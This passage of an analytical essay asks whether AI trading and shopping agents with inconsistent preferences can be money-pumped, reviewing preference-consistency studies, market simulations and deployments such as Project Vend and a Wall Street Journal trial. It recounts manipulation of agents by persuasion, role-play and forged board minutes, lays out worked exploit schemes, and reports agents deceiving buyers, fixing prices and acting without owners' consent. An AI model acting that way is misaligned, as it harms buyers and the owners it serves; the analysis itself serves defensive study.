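The trained buyer did better than the others against every kind of seller, although it got much less from the unyielding one. It had met none of the hostile sellers in training, so it had learned something more general than how to beat a particular opponent. But these sellers tested whether the buyer would give in to pressure. None looked for inconsistencies in its preferences or tried to exploit them.

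Liu and colleagues also did not measure coherence in the sense of transitive preferences. They recorded scores, opening offers, how often the parties reached a deal, how much of the possible saving the buyer got, how long the talks lasted and how often the buyer exceeded its budget. Each negotiation concerned a single product, so the buyer never had to choose between products, and no sequence of offers could have led it through a cycle. The trained model could have cyclic preferences among a cologne, a book and a lamp and still get the same results.

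The budget figures come closest to showing that training can remove a self-defeating habit. The buyer broke its budget in 10.35% of negotiations before training and 0.10% afterwards. Offering more than the budget was a dominated choice under the scoring rule, since it earned −1 and walking away earned 0. The penalty applied as soon as the buyer made the offer, whether or not the seller would have accepted it. The habit almost disappeared within the first few rounds of training, without anyone having to profit from it. However, this worked because Liu and colleagues had anticipated the problem and written a penalty for it, and because the buyer overbid often enough for the penalty to matter.

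Correcting a cycle among products would require different training, in which the buyer could exchange one purchase for another and was scored on what it ended up with. Even then, training would correct its choices only in the exchanges that occurred, or in ones similar enough for the lesson to carry over. Markets and natural selection have the same limit, because they remove an incoherent preference only if it puts the agent at a disadvantage in situations that actually arise. A preference that has never done so can persist until an exploiter takes advantage of it with an offer that nobody has made before.

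## What do tests show about exploiting the preferences of AI agents?

Researchers have started to look for inconsistencies that language models, the text-generating systems that most AI agents run on, still have after training. They have found many inconsistent answers, but these can have several causes, some of which would help an exploiter much more than others.

### What an exploiter could do with inconsistent answers

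If a model's choices form the same cycle whenever someone asks it to choose, a trader can charge it for one swap after another, as in the example of the agent with three pieces of fruit.

The answers may instead be partly random. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and chatbots usually draw the word at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. For example, an agent might value an apple at several dollars more than a quince but make a mistake in 5% of its answers. A trader keeps offering it a quince for its apple plus $1. The agent accepts by mistake after 20 offers on average, then pays another $1 to get the apple back. The trader makes about 9.5 cents per offer without finding any cycle in the agent's preferences. If the agent considered each offer three times and followed the majority, and its mistakes were independent,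 its error rate would fall to 0.7% and the trader's income to 1.4 cents per offer. If the agent always gave its most likely answer, it would never make the mistake, and the trader would earn nothing.

A model's answers may also depend on the wording of a question or the order of its options. Suppose an agent favours whichever investment fund comes first on a list, as strongly as if that fund paid an extra 0.5% a year. A broker with two identical funds could put the fund the agent doesn't own at the top each year and charge 0.4% for switching. On $100,000 he would collect $400 a year. He needs to control the list, but not to know the agent's views on funds. The agent's owner could stop him by having the agent consider the funds in both orders and switch only if it chose the same fund both times.

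### An early argument that language models can be pumped

Before these tests, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models' predictions are open to Dutch books and their choices to money pumps. Goldstein's reason is that the models choose the most likely description of an action, which is different from choosing the action with the best expected results.

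In one of his examples, the probability of a "yes" answer is 40% for whether A is true, 40% for B, and 80% for "A or B". These probabilities are consistent if A and B can't both be true. But a system that turns them into answers by always choosing the more likely one will be inconsistent, because it will say no to A, no to B, and yes to "A or B".

Goldstein's argument is about what an ideally rational model could do, so we can't infer from it how often real models form cycles or how much anyone would earn from them. Goldstein assumes that a model's probabilities for words follow the meaning of the sentences, and that the model is uncertain about likelihoods and preferences. He concedes that a model may escape the problem within one conversation, where it can take its earlier answers into account. An exploiter may therefore need to start a new conversation for each offer. Goldstein suggests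 that people might use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system, but this would work only if the system kept accepting the trades.

### Prices that don't add up

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a task a shopping agent might face. They gave each model a short description of a person's wishes, such as a traveller saying that a low fare mattered most, and asked for the most this person would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel room. They also showed the model pairs of offers and asked how much the price of one would have to change for the person to like both equally.

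The answers ought to fit together. If the model values x and y at U(x) and U(y), and they cost p and q, then y's price should have to change by

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

For example, suppose an AI agent values two flights at $400 and $350 for a person, and they cost $300 and $280. The person would gain $100 from the first and $70 from the second, so the second should have to become $30 cheaper to match the first.

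Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. Ford and colleagues averaged the answers, then looked for the single set of values that best fitted them. The dollar figures below are the typical errors left after that fit. The other columns compare the models' answers about pairs with the values they gave to single items.

| Model | Flights | Apartments, per month | Hotels, per night | Pairs with a detectable conflict | Pairs where the conflict reversed the choice |
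|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 | $38 | $109 | 41 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 | $48 | $104 | 37 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 | $52 | $106 | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 | $74 | $128 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 | $142 | $198 | 42 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 | $65 | $247 | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The errors were 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions were rather artificial, with ratings from half a star to five stars and prices from $100 to $1,000 a night. Ford and colleagues warn against comparing the three categories directly.

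Randomness alone can't explain these results. The researchers divided the questions into nine sets, one for each combination of category and description, and tested whether chance could account for the errors. They ruled out chance in all nine sets for five of the models, but in only four sets for Qwen.

The conflict resembles the preference reversals found in people. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models are more or less consistent than the customers they would shop for. Their test also assumes that a dollar matters equally at every price, and someone with a tight budget could have good reasons to violate that assumption.

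### Turning the answers into trades

To see how a trader might use such a conflict, suppose an agent values a transferable ticket for an evening flight at $340 and one for a morning flight at $330 when it considers each alone. When it compares them at equal prices, it judges the morning flight to be $15 better. These amounts are invented, but the conflict is within the range that Ford and colleagues found for flights.

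| Trade | Agent's ticket | Agent's cash |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | $1,000 |
| Buys the evening ticket for $339 | evening | $661 |
| Pays $14 to swap it for the morning ticket | morning | $647 |
| Sells the morning ticket for $331 | none | $978 |

Each trade gains the agent $1 according to the answer it gives at that point, but the agent ends up with no ticket and $22 less. The trader can repeat the trades if the agent doesn't learn from the loss.

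The trader needs the agent to sell for only slightly more than it would pay, which the students in Loomes and colleagues' experiment were generally unwilling to do. If this agent wanted 10% more than its stated value, the trader would pay about $364 for the morning ticket and lose $11 on the round. Ford and colleagues asked only about buying prices, so their results don't show what price a model would sell at.

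An exploiter might make a larger profit by dividing a change into small steps. Ford and colleagues also divided changes, such as a shorter flight or a bigger apartment, into up to 16 steps and asked the models to value each step. For GPT-OSS 120B, the sum of these values differed from its value for the whole change by an average of 8% of the price with two steps and 36% with 16. For Claude Opus 4.8, the difference grew from 6% to 17%.

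If the small steps add up to more than the whole change is worth to the agent, a trader could sell it the improvements one at a time and then buy them all back at once. If they add up to less, the trader could sell them all at once and buy them back one at a time. But this part of the study used only four examples, and the error did not grow with every increase in the number of steps.

Conflicting preferences may be easier to detect in AI agents than in people, because a trader can buy access to a widely used model and ask it thousands of questions before he trades with an agent that runs on it. Ford and colleagues used 4,500 answers per model in their main test. Once the trader had found a conflict, he could try to exploit it in every agent that ran on the same model. He wouldn't know an agent's private instructions, which may affect its answers, but he could test his trades on many plausible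 descriptions of a customer and spread the cost over many victims.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for inconsistent choices without asking about money. They tested seven models whose developers have published the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Given two items at a time, the models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the American city with more people or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. Each category had 50 items.

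Chawla and colleagues used four wordings, presented the options in both orders and labelled them randomly. They tested whether a single ranking with random errors could produce the choices. Under the kind of random error they considered, if a model chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, it should choose X over Z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices.

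For nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large to be explained by a single ranking with random errors. The intransitivity remained significant when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

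They propose that a model may draw on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Such a mixture can produce cycles, just as a vote among company directors can. In their fitted models, the effective number of rankings varied from 1 to almost 5. But the fit for Gemma 4 31B required only one ranking on three of the four tasks, though its choices were still significantly intransitive, so a mixture can't be the whole explanation.

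If an agent switches between rankings, an exploiter may not need a preference cycle. Suppose an agent values A at $5 more than B in half of its conversations, and B at $5 more than A in the other half. A trader can start a new conversation for each offer and charge $1 to swap the good the agent has for the other one. The agent will accept half the time, so he makes an average of 50 cents per offer. If it kept one ranking for a whole conversation, it would pay for at most one swap in that conversation. The trader could also charge more than if the agent were choosing randomly out of indecision, because the agent may strongly prefer one good while a particular ranking applies.

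Nobody can trade in these moral choices or jokes. Inconsistent answers about cities are mistaken beliefs, so exploiting them requires a Dutch book instead of a money pump. Suppose a model says that city A is bigger than B, B is bigger than C, and C is bigger than A. At most two of these statements can be true. If the model risks $3 to win $1 on each statement, it will lose at least $1 overall. But if it accepts only even odds, it might make money.

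### Transitive choices about investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, got results that seem much more reassuring. They asked 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several smaller open-weight models, to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

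Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available. For sets of three portfolios where a model's choices implied a ranking, four models chose in line with that ranking every time. The others did so in at least 95.7% of cases, except Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 85.7%.

Irrelevant features had a much larger effect. When options A and B were the same portfolio, an unbiased model would have chosen each letter half the time. Buchanan and Foster scored the models from 0, for always picking the same letter, to 1, for no bias, and nine of the 12 scored below 0.1. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it could matter when they are nearly equal and one costs more.

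They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. This should not have changed the odds of choosing one of the original portfolios over the other. If it multiplies or divides those odds by k, their score is

2/(1 + k).

The average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.92 corresponds to the odds changing by about 17%, and a score of 0.12 to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Unlike Broome's Maurice, a model has no good reason to let the extra portfolio affect its choice, since that portfolio is worse in every respect.

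A seller could use this sensitivity by adding a bad product to a list to make a more expensive one look better. This would usually change an agent's choice only if the agent was already nearly indifferent, because Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were more stable than the strength of their preferences. An exploiter would therefore have to find near ties or accept small fees.

### Why the results can all be right

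The studies test different kinds of consistency. A model can rank three flights consistently and still give dollar values that don't add up. In Ford and colleagues' study, conflicts over amounts were common, but they reversed the model's choice in at most one pair in eight. A test that recorded only the model's choices would have missed most of these conflicts.

Chawla and colleagues' condition is stricter than ordinary transitivity. Suppose a model chooses X over Y 60% of the time, Y over Z 60% of the time, and X over Z 55% of the time. Its most frequent choices give a consistent ranking of X, Y, Z, so Buchanan and Foster would count them as transitive. But the choices violate Chawla and colleagues' condition because 55% is less than 60%. Some of the violations Chawla and colleagues found were full cycles, like the one with the athlete, but a violation doesn't have to be a cycle.

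The questions also differed in difficulty. Two numbers, return and risk, describe a portfolio completely, so a simple rule for weighing one against the other can rank any number of portfolios. A choice between an athlete and an old woman can involve several values, with no obvious way to weigh them against each other. Buchanan and Foster also presented each pair of portfolios in both orders and averaged out the effect of position before testing transitivity. That is a sensible way to measure underlying preferences, but an exploiter wouldn't correct for position, because doing so would help the agent.

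They warn that someone could use a model's cyclic choices to take money from the person it represents. But their experiment and the other two collected answers to separate questions. None ran a money pump against an AI agent, so the experiments don't show that an agent with real holdings would keep accepting offers until it had lost money.

To test this, researchers would need to give an agent goods and money, find a conflict in its choices, and make the offers that should exploit it. Some agents should remember their past trades, and others should have no memory of them. A comparison group would get the same kinds of offers in random order, to show how much the exploiter's choice of offers contributed to any losses. Berg and colleagues' experiment with human subjects is a model for this.

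### Hostile traders in simulated markets

Several research groups have put AI agents into markets with dishonest counterparties. These experiments come closer to real trading, but the dishonest parties exploited weaknesses other than the agents' preferences.

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiation tasks for AI agents. In a small safety test, a scripted buyer offered a seller its full asking price but added an extreme clause to the contract, such as a right to refunds for a century or to renew a lease for life at a frozen rent. The clause was written in ordinary prose, which the market's software couldn't check. Sellers running on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct consistently noticed and refused these clauses.

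This attack relied on hidden terms and a weak platform rule. A seller with consistent preferences could have lost money by overlooking the clause. The refusals are encouraging evidence that these models read contracts carefully, but we can't infer from them how the models would respond to a series of swaps that each look attractive.

In the main AgenticPay tasks, the agents lost potential gains without any hostile trader. Buyers and sellers placed different values on terms such as delivery time, so both could benefit by trading one term for another. On average, their agreements achieved only 57% to 67% of the greatest possible joint gain, depending on the model. Some of the possible gain went to neither side. The researchers had given each agent a consistent set of values, so these losses came from poor bargaining, not from cycles in those values.

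Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated markets for second-hand goods in *BazaarBench*. They first ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents and goods taken from eBay listings. They then tested five models by giving each control of 20 agents for another week, under different instructions. One set of instructions told the agents to take money from others by listing goods they didn't own and exaggerating the condition of goods they did.

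With ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. Hostile instructions raised this to 33.4%. GPT-5.4's share rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, but GPT-5.5's rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent per week, mostly because sellers took money for goods they never had.

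The extra income depended heavily on what the buyers checked. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results assuming that buyers who inspected an item before confirming the deal would notice any problem and refuse it. Under that assumption, hostile instructions raised weekly earnings only from $17.65 to $18.18.

The sellers used false information about stock and condition, and took advantage of a platform that did not reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer. All five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer even with ordinary instructions. Adding sales targets and deadlines increased these attempts from 71 to 107. A buyer could lose out to a seller who was only trying to meet its targets, but this doesn't show that inconsistent preferences caused the loss. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the buyers had cyclic preferences or look for sellers who exploited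 such preferences.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes another simulation, in which both buyers and sellers were GPT-4o agents. Each seller chose what quality of goods to produce and what quality to advertise. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and their ratings took time to appear. The paper reports that the sellers exploited weaknesses in this reputation system without being told to.

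With invented prices, it is easy to see why lying could pay. Suppose goods advertised as high quality sell for $10, and cost $6 to make if the claim is true or $2 if it is false. An honest seller earns $4 on each sale, and a dishonest one earns $8. Now suppose the seller attaches a warrant, a deposit of $7 that goes to the buyer, less a small fee, if the buyer proves the claim false. A successful challenge leaves a dishonest seller with $1. If buyers challenge false claims with probability c, lying earns an average of

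8 − 7c

dollars, which is less than the honest $4 when c is above about 57%. Lei and colleagues found that warrants of this kind reduced deception.

These sellers exploited false information and slow ratings. The warrant addresses that problem by making lying expensive, but it would not protect an agent from a money pump, because a trader can run one while describing every item truthfully.

Lying also looks easier than running a money pump. In BazaarBench, a seller running on GPT-OSS-120B listed a vacuum cleaner it didn't own and accepted an offer of $150. It needed no stock and no knowledge of the buyer's other preferences, and it would keep the $150 from that one sale if the buyer confirmed the deal without checking. The hypothetical flight-ticket trader makes $22 from three trades, and only if he has found the right conflict in the buyer's preferences and has two tickets to deliver. An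 exploiter willing to lie would have little reason to look for cycles unless buyers or the platform made lying unprofitable.

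## Do deployed AI agents face exploiters of this kind?

Outside simulations, AI agents have also begun to run shops, haggle over second-hand goods and trade in financial markets. Some have lost money, and people deliberately caused some of the losses. The fullest record comes from *Project Vend* (2025), in which Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office.

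### How the shopkeeper lost money

The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payments. An agent that Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees. In *Project Vend*, a blog post about the experiment, Willison quotes the agent's instructions to generate profits and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

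Anthropic describes several losses that required no effort from an exploiter. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the neighboring staff refrigerator. When employees started ordering cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal, Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

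Staff talked Claudius into other losses. They persuaded it to issue discount codes, which other customers then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

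The cube sales are hard to place in either group because Anthropic has given two explanations for the losses. It first blamed the agent's lack of research, but six months later it said that mischievous employees had goaded the agent into selling at a substantial loss. Both may be true, since an agent that hasn't checked its costs is easier to persuade to sell below them.

The cube sales look rather like a money pump. To use invented figures, if the shop buys a cube for $80 and sells it for $60, it ends up with its original stock and $20 less. But an agent with perfectly consistent preferences would do the same if it didn't know what the cube had cost. A customer could have repeated the cycle by selling the cube back to the shop for $80, but Anthropic doesn't mention anyone trying this.

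The discounts were less clearly a loss to the agent itself. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful led it to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If the agent wants to please customers as well as make money, it gets something for each discount, and the loss falls on the shop's owner, who asked only for profit. The return of the discount codes is better evidence of inconsistency, because the agent had decided against them and Anthropic reports no change in the business that would explain the reversal. Even so, customers only had to ask again, not lead the agent through a cycle of trades.

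### What changed when the shop made money

In the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. It also got a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports steady weekly profits from October 2025.

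These figures make the manager look more useful than it was. It refused over 100 of Claudius's requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The shop gives up the whole price of an item with a refund or credit, but usually only part of it with a discount. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of its manager, and gives more credit to a rule that made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

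Anthropic adds that staff had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which helped. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from a tougher agent and how much from less determined customers. Losses to persuasion depend on how many people try to persuade the agent and how hard they try, but selling below cost loses money to any ordinary customer who likes the price and buys.

Staff later talked Claudius, without any evidence, into announcing that a colleague had become the shop's chief executive. Some also tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price. This was the closest anyone in Project Vend came to the textbook exploiter, because they had noticed that the agent might misprice gold, they could resell the bars, and they could reach the agent on Slack at any time. But the inconsistency was between the shop's price and the market price, so an agent with consistent preferences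 that was careless about prices would have been just as good a target.

### Journalists with forged papers

In November 2025, as its own staff were losing interest, Anthropic let the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom test both versions of the shopkeeper for three weeks. The *Journal*'s Joanna Stern wrote an account of the test, which the Greek newspaper *To Vima* republished.

The version from the first phase followed its rules while only a handful of people could message it. Then the *Journal* gave nearly 70 journalists access. One tried to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and after they had exchanged more than 140 messages, it announced that everything would be free for a day. Another cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave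 them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

The newer version, managed by a second agent called Seymour Cash, refused price cuts for a while. Then the reporter behind the Soviet story produced a forged company document and the minutes of an invented board meeting, which suspended the manager's authority and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the papers and made everything free again.

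The journalists knew their job was to break the shop, and Anthropic says the model had fewer guardrails than the ones its customers use. The trial is therefore good evidence of what such people could do, but not of how often a real shop would meet them.

Their methods did not depend on a conflict in the agent's preferences. An agent with consistent preferences that obeyed its board would also have stopped charging if it believed the forged minutes. The long exchange about the Soviet machine is harder to interpret, because it may have changed the agent's beliefs about itself or weakened its preference for profit. In either case, the reporter used her repeated access to keep arguing, not to offer a series of trades. Once the snacks were free, she had nothing more to gain from a cycle of trades.

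### Haggling through a weaker model

People can also do badly when nobody deceives their agent. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude models trade second-hand goods on behalf of 69 employees (*Project Deal*, 2026). Each person spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and received $100 to spend. The agents bargained over Slack without checking back with anyone. In the version of the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

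Anthropic did not make this market especially adversarial. But it ran four versions in parallel, and in two of them it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. If the models were equally good, chance would produce gaps this large about 3% and 1.5% of the time. Anthropic notes that Opus may also have found better opportunities to trade, in which case the figures overstate its skill at haggling.

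The same owner sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when Opus handled the sale and $38 when Haiku did. Suppose the owner would have taken anything above $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80. The owner gains $35 and the buyer $15 at the higher price, compared with $8 and $42 at the lower one.

The owner bargains at a disadvantage, but the sale still leaves her better off than keeping the bicycle, and she doesn't end up where she started. In a money pump, she would repeatedly buy the bicycle back for $65 and sell it again for $38, losing $27 each time. The stronger agent doesn't need the owner's preferences to be inconsistent, since a poor negotiator with consistent preferences would also accept the low price.

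The losses in Project Deal were also hypothetical. People exchanged their goods according to a version in which every agent ran on Opus, so nobody got a worse price because of Haiku.

Participants did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku, but the sample is too small to tell us much. An owner who doesn't notice a loss has no reason to replace the agent, so losses like these would create little coherence pressure even if incoherence had caused them.

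One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He probably wouldn't have bought it himself, but nobody had exploited him. The short interview just hadn't given the agent enough information.

### Fake shops and fake bargains

Outside Anthropic's office, agents also deal with sellers who try to defraud any buyer they can. KPBS's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (November 2026) reported that 59% of consumers planned to use AI to help with their winter shopping. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reported that only 24% would let an agent shop and pay for them.

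Fraudsters can use AI to copy a real shop within hours. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* describes research by Podqi, a firm that looks for intellectual property infringement. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and other tools where to buy particular brands, and more than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. Perplexity, for example, recommended a copy of the clothing brand Stussy's shop as the official one.

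Using a bad website to answer a question is different from buying from it, and Podqi has a business interest in the problem. People fall for these shops too. WLRN's *Is this product AI?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which about one in three American adults reported buying something online that was counterfeit, or that never arrived and wasn't refunded.

A blogger tested how AI models respond to a fake bargain, and Search Engine Journal republished the article. The test was not peer reviewed, but the blogger published every request and answer. Nine models shopped for Christmas presents in 6,156 trials, choosing each time from ten invented listings. In about half of the trials, one listing was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a quarter or less of the others' prices.

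The models bought the fake 37% of the time it was available. Claude Opus never bought it. Google's top model bought it on 16% of trips, OpenAI's on 22%, and the six cheaper models on 39% to 60%. The blogger tested the models directly, so shopping apps with their own checks might do better.

In 315 cases a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those it bought the fake anyway. This isn't necessarily inconsistent. Suppose a candle is worth $30 to the shopper, and a genuine one costs $24 while a suspicious one costs $6. The genuine candle leaves the shopper $6 better off. The suspicious one leaves him $24 better off if it is real and $6 worse off if it is fake, so on average it is the better purchase if it has more than a 40% chance of being real. Asking the shopper before buying would have been more sensible. The models were able to, but they asked only ten times in those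 315 cases, always about the size of some slippers.

The effect of listing order is better evidence of incoherence. The models bought the fake 65% of the time when it was listed first and 34% of the time when it wasn't, although the choice was otherwise the same. A fraudster who reached the top of the list would benefit from this without knowing anything about the agent's preferences. But the shopper loses money in a single sale, because the description is false.

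In September 2026, six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, warned of similar dangers: fraud, impersonation of agents and merchants, and uncertainty about who pays when something goes wrong. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* reports that they also worried about agents entering card details directly into websites or steering customers towards payment methods with weaker protection.

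*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 kinds of attack on agents that trade and pay, drawn from academic papers, industry reports and actual incidents. None is named for a preference cycle, though *SoK* does warn that an opponent could use persuasion or misleading framing to get better terms in a negotiation. The lack of such a category is only weak evidence that money pumps are absent, because a survey of known attacks can't include ones that nobody has looked for.

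### A quarter of a million dollars in one transfer

The largest loss among these cases came from a single payment. In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to turn this into $1 million. ForkLog reports that strangers then created a token named after the bot and gave it 5% of the supply. An X user asked the bot for a small sum to pay for his uncle's medical treatment, and it sent him all its tokens, worth about $250,000.

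Estimates of the loss vary. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* reports that the recipient made only about $40,000, because there weren't enough buyers willing to pay near the quoted price for so many tokens.

Pash explained that the bot had misjudged its balance after a technical fault wiped its memory. The man who asked for money may have invented the story about his uncle, but he asked for far less than he got. A bot with consistent preferences could have made the same payment after the same fault, so we can't infer from the size of the loss whether this bot was open to a money pump.

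### How the cases meet the four conditions

| Case | Detection | Design | Capital | Repeated access | Main cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, selling below cost | not needed | not needed | the price of a cube | not needed | prices quoted without research |
| Project Vend, discounts | staff saw that the agent gave in | requests and arguments | almost none | for months | eagerness to please |
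| *Wall Street Journal* trial | journalists looked for weaknesses | persuasion and forged papers | almost none | for three weeks | deception and persistence |
| Project Deal | nobody looked | ordinary haggling | $100 a person | not needed | a weaker negotiator |
| Fake shops and bargains | no particular agent in mind | a false website or listing | little | one sale is enough | false information |
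| Lobstar Wilde | nobody looked | a plea for a small sum | none | one message | a technical fault |

The Anthropic staff and the journalists met all four conditions, if finding any weakness counts as detection. But none of the published accounts describes anyone finding or exploiting a preference cycle. So AI agents do face exploiters, but the known ones mostly rely on deception and the agent's tendency to accommodate people.

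This record probably understates how common money pumps are. A shop that gives away a PlayStation is likely to be reported, but a trader who takes $22 from a traveller's agent may never be discovered. The participants in Project Deal did not notice price differences equal to about a fifth of the median price, even when a survey asked them about their deals. Most of these agents also had little chance to complete a cycle, since a snack shop rarely buys its snacks back and a shopping agent rarely sells anything.

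Eagerness to please may also make an agent incoherent. Suppose an agent sells a drink for $3 in the morning but gives the same drink away after a long conversation in the afternoon. If it also bought drinks for $2, a persuasive customer could get one for free and sell it back the next morning. He would have created the inconsistency rather than detected it. But an exploiter who can get a PlayStation for free has little reason to make a $2 trade.

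Exploiters may gain less from deception as agents become harder to fool. The top models were generally better at avoiding the fake bargain, and Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that a later Claude model running a simulated shop bargained hard and fixed prices with its rivals. But newer models don't necessarily have consistent preferences. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, often gave conflicting answers in Ford and colleagues' study. An exploiter who can no longer fool such a model might be more inclined to exploit those conflicts.

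### How much can limits prevent?

Several retail brokers introduced AI trading agents in 2026. The personal-finance site Finder compared the agents at Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull in an article carried by Boston 25 News, and found that customers bear the risk of a bad decision at all five. Robinhood gives the agent a separately funded account and notifies the customer of each trade. Coinbase lets customers limit the agent's capital, the assets it may trade and the size of each trade. Webull connects the agent directly to the customer's main account.

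A spending cap limits how much a pump can take, but the limit depends on how the cap counts payments. In the invented example with flight tickets, the agent pays out $353 in each round and gets $331 back. Suppose it has a cap of $1,000. If the cap counts every payment, the trader can complete two rounds and make $44. If money from sales restores the cap, each round uses up only $22, so the trader can complete 30 rounds and make $660 before the agent has too little left for another. A cap on the size of each purchase could rule out the tickets but would not stop the fruit trader's $1 swaps.

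A cap on purchases doesn't prevent other kinds of loss. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the shopkeeper agent at the *Journal* started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 at a time without approval. A PlayStation costs several times that, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit failed. The agent could also give away its stock without spending anything.

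ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to require their approval for every purchase. This would slow an exploiter down, but the shopper might still miss the pump, because paying $14 to move from an evening flight to a morning one looks sensible on its own. A running total of what the agent has spent, next to what it now owns, would make the pump easier to notice. Approval also only helps if the agent waits for it, and KPBS mentions users whose agents acted without their consent, in one case by booking a hotel.

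Another AI agent may be a poor approver. Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius, approved about eight in nine requests for leniency. A second copy of the traveller's agent would probably value the flights in the same conflicting ways and approve all three ticket trades.

Platforms can also block an exploiter's access, which would stop him from reaching the same agent again, but they may find it hard to tell him from an ordinary customer. BetaNews' *AI-driven fake shoppers target Black Friday retailers* (2025) describes a study of 11 large shopping sites by Data Dome, a fraud-prevention firm. Only 27% of the sites effectively blocked automated account creation, and shoppers' agents and malicious bots went through nearly identical steps to open an account. A suspicious trader who is banned may soon return under another name, and a site that blocks all bots will also turn away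 honest shoppers' agents.

These measures also do not rule out losses to standing offers. Suppose an agent with $5,000 in a brokerage account has cyclic preferences among three funds and moves all its money to a different fund every trading day. If each move loses 0.05% to the gap between buying and selling prices, the account loses about $590 over a year of 252 trading days. Every trade could stay within the customer's limits, and no other trader needs to know the agent exists. The customer would receive at least 252 notifications, though, and would probably become suspicious well before the end of the year.

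### What would count as evidence of a real pump?

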